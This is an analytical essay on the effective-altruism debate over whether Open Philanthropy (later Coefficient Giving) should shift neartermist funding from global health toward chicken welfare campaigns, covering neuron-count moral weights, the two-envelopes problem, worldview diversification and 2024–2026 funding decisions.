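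Grilo has moved towards basing moral weight on neuron counts but hasn't settled on a weight. In his 2026 comments, he makes moral weight proportional to the number of neurons raised to a power *n* and reports results for a range of values. When *n* is 0, every animal with neurons counts equally, and when it is 1, a human counts as much as 389 chickens. An *n* of 0.188 fits the estimates in Fischer's book well and gives a chicken about a third of a human's weight. Grilo considers values up to 2 reasonable, and at 2 a human counts as much as about 150,000 chickens.

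With McDoodles's inputs, nets beat the average past campaign if *n* is above 1.3, and beat the next grant if *n* is above 1. Simnegar finds values above 1 implausible. Grilo replies that he doesn't know how to check, so he won't rule them out.

Grilo also no longer treats his old estimate as a guide to the overall effect of chicken campaigns, because it ignored soil invertebrates such as ants and termites, whose numbers change with the amount of farmland. He now has little idea whether chicken reforms raise or lower total welfare, and would rather fund research on comparisons between species.

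### Which species' value to hold fixed

A funder who is unsure whether neuron counts matter might give them some weight and take an average. In the comments on *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that this average depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. This is a version of the two-envelopes problem, a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a careless average makes swapping seem worthwhile whichever one you hold.

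Grilo worked through an example. Rethink Priorities had considered twelve models, one of which used neuron counts, so he gave a 1/12 chance to a human being worth 389 chickens and an 11/12 chance to a human being worth 3.01, the reciprocal of 0.332. With the human's value fixed at 1, the chicken's expected value is

$$\frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{389} + \frac{11}{12} \times \frac{1}{3.01} \approx 0.305$$

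and a human is worth about 3.3 chickens. With the chicken's value fixed at 1, the human's expected value is

$$\frac{1}{12} \times 389 + \frac{11}{12} \times 3.01 \approx 35$$

The beliefs are the same in both cases, but the answers differ by more than a factor of ten. Fixing the human's value assumes that human suffering matters equally on either theory. The neuron theory can then only make chickens matter less, and at odds of 1 in 12 it hardly changes the average. Fixing the chicken's value assumes instead that chicken suffering matters equally on either theory. The neuron theory then makes humans matter enormously, so it dominates the average even at those odds.

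Rethink Priorities fixed the human's value. Shulman thought that this largely determined its conclusions in advance.

St. Jules argued that human experience is the natural fixed point because people know their own experiences directly and form theories about other minds by starting from them. On his view, the uncertainty is about how far other animals share the relevant capacities. This is a decent reason to prefer the human unit, but it doesn't quite answer Shulman, because a person can know exactly how a toothache feels without knowing whether its importance depends on the amount of computation behind it.

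Fischer replied that Rethink Priorities had considered the problem and still thought its approach worth developing. He also wanted any alternative to include theories on which small brains feel more, not just those on which they feel less, because otherwise whichever unlikely theory gives humans the biggest advantage would dominate the calculation.

Grilo suggested taking a weighted geometric mean, which gives about 4.5 chickens per human whether the human's or the chicken's value is held fixed. Shulman answered with an analogy in which someone compares the mass of all humanity with one person's using twelve measures, one of total mass and eleven of mass per head. The geometric mean would make humanity less than ten times as heavy as one person. Grilo replied that we know masses add up, but nobody knows the right way to measure welfare, so it makes sense to spread the weight across several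 measures. Another drawback of the geometric mean is that it falls to zero if even one theory gives chickens no value.

Applying these weights to McDoodles's cost inputs shows how much the choice matters for chickens:

| How the chicken's weight is set | Chicken's weight | Campaigns relative to nets, past average | Next dollar, at one-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with the human's value fixed | 0.305 | 625 | 125 |
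| Geometric mean | 0.22 | 455 | 91 |
| Average with the chicken's value fixed | 0.028 | 58 | 12 |
| Neuron count alone | 0.0026 | 5.3 | 1.05 |

Shulman said that the effect is smaller for chickens and enormous for shrimp, lobsters and flies. A human has roughly a million times as many neurons as a shrimp. With the same 1/12 and 11/12 odds, and Rethink Priorities' median of 0.031 for shrimp, a human is worth about 35 shrimp if we fix the human's value and about 83,000 if we fix the shrimp's. Shulman rejected Rethink Priorities' estimates for tiny animals on these grounds, though he still favoured more animal funding at the margin.

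## Whether the funder should move money on this comparison

Oehlsen explained in her reply to *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* that Open Philanthropy disputed Simnegar's ratio and was also unsure whether to base its funding on such a ratio.

### Two separate bars

The animal programme and the human programmes each had a rough "bar", a minimum amount of good per dollar that a grant had to clear. Staff tried to equalise marginal returns within each side, but not between them. Their methods allowed a direct comparison, though nobody had checked whether the two sets of assumptions were consistent enough for one. Open Phil didn't know whether it should equalise returns across species, and planned to think more about this in 2024.

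Open Phil estimates that the returns on its next animal grant and its next human grant are within one order of magnitude of each other, a gap that Oehlsen considered well inside the margin of error. Simnegar asked whether a gap of several orders of magnitude would change the budget. Oehlsen expected that it would if Open Phil also became confident that it should equalise returns, but not immediately, because programme staff need plenty of notice.

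Oehlsen did not say which side was ahead. She also left Simnegar's three questions unanswered. She was wary of sharing precise numbers in case people read too much into them, and she couldn't promise a date for publishing more because Open Phil had a lot of other research under way. But the direction of the gap matters a great deal. Suppose that, within each cause, every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good. If the next animal dollar does *k* times as much good as the next human dollar at the 17/83 split, the animal share that would equalise returns is

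$$s = \frac{0.17k}{0.17k + 0.83}$$

If *k* is 1, the existing 17% share for animals is right. If it is 10, animals should get 67%, and if it is 0.1, they should get 2%. Values of *k* "within one order of magnitude" of 1 therefore support anything from Simnegar's proposal to nearly closing the animal programme. Animals reach half the budget when *k* is about 5, but *k* has to be higher if returns on animal spending fall faster than this simple model assumes.

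The two bars give a rough idea of the exchange rate that Oehlsen withheld. A commenter in *Discussion thread* (2024) quoted Bollard's estimate, made about four years earlier, that the average dollar spent on corporate campaigns and supporting work achieved the equivalent of sparing seven animals a year of complete suffering. Bollard hoped the programme's last dollar would do about as well. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the funder rates a health grant at 1,000x if it saves a year of healthy life for $100. The human bar in late 2023 was about 2,100x, or $48 per year of healthy life.

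At Bollard's rate, $48 spares about 330 animals one year each of complete suffering. The two bars therefore match only if preventing one such year counts for about 1/330 of a year of healthy human life. If it counts for 0.332 of a year, Rethink Priorities' median for chickens, the last dollar spent on animals does about 110 times as much good as the last dollar spent on humans, which is close to Simnegar's marginal figure of 100. The inputs are rough and come from different years, and Open Phil never said it wanted the bars to match.

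### What separate budgets can justify

James Özden, another commenter, assumed that Open Phil's estimates favored spending on animals, and asked why it then spent about six times as much on humans. (Simnegar's figures imply closer to five.) He thought uncertainty was a reason to split the money closer to evenly, then adjust as the evidence improved.

Uncertainty doesn't imply an even split either. Two causes can be equally good at the margin while one receives five times as much money, because it has five times as many good projects. Özden's argument about the direction of change is stronger. If the next dollar does more good when spent on animals, and marginal returns should be equal across causes, the animal share should rise.

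Worldview diversification is inconsistent with the second of those conditions. A commenter on Simnegar's *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (2024), which compares animal welfare with global health, thought the whole point of separate budgets was to discourage such comparisons. On this reading, the value the budget implies for a chicken is a by-product of a compromise between people with different outlooks, not an estimate of how much chickens feel.

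A decent argument supports this kind of compromise. Karnofsky thought the true ratio between the two causes was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where both are similarly cost-effective. If he is right, a central estimate near 1 with huge error bars means that one cause is probably far better, but nobody knows which. That gives a funder reason to hedge if it distrusts its average estimate, which can depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, though a funder that maximises expected value would still follow the average.

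But hedging is not a reason to choose 17% in particular. Fischer pointed out that worldview diversification has no clear procedure for setting an allocation, so it is hard to say what its supporters should do by their own standards. One commenter proposed giving half the money on the assumption that a human's value is fixed and half on the assumption that a small animal's is, and guessed that about half would then go to animals. St. Jules replied that fixing the human's value has no single opposite, since one could equally fix the value of a shrimp, an elephant or a laptop.

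Grilo noticed that Open Phil had opened six new areas of human-focused work in the few years before Simnegar's post. It could have used some of that growth to raise the animal share without closing anything. He also argued that a funder implicitly compares the causes whenever it sets a budget, so it might as well state the comparison and let people criticise it.

The same funder has moved money on much smaller differences between human programmes, which weakens the margin-of-error defence. In Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Berger and his colleague Otis Reid report that staff estimates for a sample of Coefficient's own grants differed from GiveWell's about threefold. Staff gave both sets of researchers equal weight and revised other assumptions, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better. This was an important reason for the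 $175 million commitment, even though Berger and Reid warned against taking the estimates literally.

A defender can say that both sides of that comparison valued human health and income, so they disagreed mostly about facts, whereas with hens people disagree about what is worth having. That is a reason to doubt whether the causes belong on one scale, but then the real objection is the disagreement about values, not the size of the error bars.

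### The comparison with AI risk

Simnegar expected Open Phil to object that worldview diversification shouldn't give a majority to a contested cause. He replied that Open Phil had already done this by spending most of its longtermist money on risks from AI in 2017, 2019 and 2021. Many thoughtful people doubted those risks and would have put nuclear war, pandemics or climate change first. He wrote that people who do worry about AI often consider it about ten times as pressing as other threats to humanity's survival. Animal campaigns had a thousandfold advantage, if animals count, so he thought they had a better claim to a majority than AI did.

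Even the tenfold lead may be too large. Simnegar's footnote cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk from AI is about three times that from pandemics. Ord was estimating the chance of a catastrophe, though, and a larger risk isn't necessarily cheaper to reduce.

One commenter objected that AI risk is still largely about what happens to humans, so potential funders find it less alienating than chicken welfare. Simnegar accepted that his analogy was crude. The objection also affects his wider argument, because people who fear AI and people who dismiss it usually agree that human survival matters. They disagree about what will happen, and events can change their minds, whereas it is hard to see what events would show how much a hen's pain matters. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), for example, Berger writes that he was at first sceptical that work on AI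 risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that years of rapid progress changed his view.

So Open Phil might reasonably follow a narrower rule, giving a majority of funding to causes with disputed facts but not to causes with disputed values. It doesn't seem to have followed that rule consistently. Longtermism also depends on a disputed moral claim, that the interests of people who may never exist should guide spending today, and Open Phil gave it a large budget. The AI precedent shows that controversy alone didn't rule out a majority, but it doesn't show that animals deserved one.

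### The worry about other donors

Karnofsky had practical reasons for keeping the portfolio mixed. He wanted to influence the way many philanthropists choose causes, and thought this would be much less likely if Open Philanthropy went "all-in on animal-focused causes". It would have less to tell donors with other interests, and its reputation would depend on one unusual cause. Working in several fields also gave it staff who could switch fields if its views changed.

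Simnegar was willing to trust Karnofsky on this, but he distinguished spending everything on animal welfare from giving it a majority of one portfolio. AI risk was also a niche cause, and he saw no sign that funding it had reduced Open Phil's giving capacity.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. That was more than double the previous year's outside money, so the funder would presumably lose more now by scaring donors away.

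Karnofsky's fear that chickens would scare philanthropists away was mostly a prediction. In *Discussion thread*, a commenter whose own animal work receives effective altruist funding argued that the campaigns are moderate and popular. Voters had approved cage-free referendums by more than 60% each time, with 78% in Massachusetts, and a European petition against cages had collected 1.4 million signatures. Animal welfare had also brought in the Navigation Fund, which gives to other effective altruist causes too. Voters and philanthropists are different audiences, but this is at least some evidence against the fear.

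### Benefits that arrive later

The philosopher Richard Chappell thought that "neartermist" was the wrong label for global health, because healthier people can work, learn and invent, which benefits others long afterwards. He suggested seeing global health programmes as a cautious way to improve the long-term future, since they almost certainly do some good now and are less likely than more speculative projects to backfire. Chicken campaigns are harder to fit into that description. Chappell accepted that, if only the near term counts, animals plausibly come first.

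Fischer answered that helping chickens still looked good when his team modelled several attitudes to risk. He admitted that the models left out long-run effects, but thought the long-run benefits of helping people would have to be very large to justify neglecting animals. Chappell replied that models without long-run effects didn't address the case he was making. How large the benefits must be depends on how much more direct good the next dollar does for hens than for humans. If it does 100 times as much, and the hen campaigns have no later benefits, then the later benefits of global health must be worth 99 times its direct benefits to match them. If it does ten times as much, they must be worth nine times its direct benefits.

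In *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, Simnegar questioned whether the long-run effects of global health work are good once animals count. People tend to eat more animals as they get richer, and the number of farmed fish has grown nearly tenfold since 1990. Human activity also contributed to what he called a 69% loss of wildlife since 1970 (the figure usually cited is the average decline across monitored populations, not the decline in the total number of animals). He concluded that he was "rather clueless" about these effects, while more humane slaughter seemed more robustly good because it hardly changes how many animals exist.

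One commenter found this chilling because, in their view, rich countries had grown by harming animals, and now their donors were wondering whether poor countries should grow. Simnegar replied that he would still bet on growth being good, but that some amount of animal suffering would outweigh it, and he wasn't sure the world was below that amount.

His other reply, which doesn't depend on doubts about growth, is that a funder seeking long-run benefits would choose different human programmes. Rohin Shah, whom Simnegar cites, pointed out that it would favour the people most able to contribute, who are probably not those in extreme poverty. It would also spend more on education than the usual health measures suggest. Grilo added that research on global priorities would probably beat GiveWell's top charities on this test. Chappell's argument might justify a large budget for helping humanity flourish,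 but it would be a surprising coincidence if the charities that save lives most cheaply today were also the best way to spend it.

### The October 2024 debate

In October 2024 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on the statement that an extra $100 million would do more good for animals than for global health. Readers marked their votes on a banner and explained them in *Discussion thread*. The vote favoured animals, and Simnegar cited it, along with surveys, as evidence that Open Phil's allocation differed greatly from what the community wanted.

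The vote was on a much smaller change than the one Simnegar had proposed. Open Phil had spent around $100 million on animals in each of 2021 and 2022, so an extra $100 million would roughly double one year's budget. The rules also let the money be spent over any period. One commenter, who had worked on corporate campaigns for several years, agreed strongly with the statement only because of that rule, and would have strongly preferred global health if groups had to spend the money within two years. Farmed animal groups already received about $200 million, and the commenter thought that, with some outstanding exceptions, most of it did less good than it would have done at GiveWell's top charities. This objection is more worrying for Simnegar than doubts from people who care little about hens, because the commenter cares about them and knows the work.

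Simnegar drew more support from his original critics. Shulman still favoured animal welfare at the margin because so few other funders support it, and McDoodles had conceded that animals came out ahead even on neuron counts. Simnegar also suspected that Open Phil's private estimates favoured animals, since Oehlsen could easily have said that global health looked better and didn't. That is a guess based on what Oehlsen left out, but the other two concessions are real. They support giving animal welfare more funding, which is easier to justify than giving it most of the neartermist budget.

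### Where the money went

Good Ventures narrowed its animal funding in 2024, when it stopped funding several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* listed wild animals and all invertebrates, including farmed shrimp, among those areas. Rethink Priorities lost support for research on both groups. Grilo had estimated that one shrimp charity's work on humane slaughter was 43,500 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. By his numbers, the foundation gave up what looked like the best animal grants. Anyone who shares Shulman's doubts about tiny animals will think it gave up much less.

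Open Philanthropy continued to fund chicken campaigns, giving Mercy For Animals $12.38 million for corporate campaigns in 2024, compared with $1 million in 2016. Berger wrote in a March 2026 letter that nearly every fund had a higher budget for the year, probably including the farm animal fund.

In the same letter, Berger came closer to accepting Simnegar's third premise than Oehlsen had. He wrote that the organisation had historically tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". Ideally, another dollar should do about the same amount of good in any of its funds, and if it doesn't, money should move. But "sometimes" leaves room for exceptions, and he still mentioned budget decisions "across worldviews". Even between human programmes, he and Reid disagree about how much diversification should count. Berger thinks it gives GiveWell's safer grants some extra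 value, while Reid thinks the estimates of returns already capture it.

Four months later, the funder applied the principle to its human programmes. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion and lowered its human bar from about 2,000x to 1,000x. It wanted this bar to match GiveWell's more closely, because with different bars it could do more good by moving money. The same reasoning would apply to hens and humans if the funder were willing to compare them. The last dollar spent on human programmes now has to do only half as much good, so unless the animal bar has fallen by as much, the comparison has moved in the animals' favour.

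More money then went to helping people. In August, Coefficient Giving gave $212 million towards a $276 million grant for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, its largest grant ever. A $165 million fund to help poorer countries adapt to cuts in health aid followed in September (Coefficient Giving, 2026). A fund for finding new uses for old drugs followed in December, with $135 million in initial commitments (Kennedy and Klemin, 2026, *Announcing the Generic Drug Repurposing Fund*).

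The largest commitment came on 30 November, when Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. The 2026 allocation brings the total to $4.5 billion over three years. Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster, and both organisations expect many more donors to support global health soon. They would rather save lives now, while it is cheaper, and help charities grow in time to use the later money. In July, staff had also argued that advanced AI might make the world much richer and reduce the future need for aid.

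None of these announcements gives a total for farm animals, so they can't be used to update Simnegar's 17%. The GiveWell figures can't replace that total, partly because money allocated isn't the same as grants made. By the end of November, the funder had made only about $373 million in GiveWell-recommended grants out of the $1 billion for 2026. Animals would need about $76 million to receive 17% of the combined total if only those grants were counted, or $205 million if the full $1 billion were counted. Including the other human programmes would raise both figures.

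Whatever the animal share is now, Coefficient Giving is almost certainly not heading for the majority that Simnegar proposed. Animals would need more than $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028, or over $1.5 billion a year, to outweigh GiveWell's recommendations alone. The yearly amount is more than seven times the $200 million that the former campaigner thought farmed animal groups were receiving from all donors in 2024.

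Other donors may provide some of the money instead. Bollard (2026) reports in *The AI Windfall* that people who recently became rich from AI had already given tens of millions of dollars to help farmed animals in 2026, and that many planned to give much more. He thought the new money could help end cages across Europe and the Americas, but expected that talent, strategy and discipline might soon limit the movement more than funding does.

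If these donors fund the best campaigns, an extra dollar from Coefficient Giving will do less for animals than it would have in 2023. But Coefficient Giving also expects new donors in global health, and it has treated that as a reason to spend sooner there, so that charities can hire and expand before the new money arrives. Animal groups are much smaller and need to grow more, so this argument applies at least as well to them.
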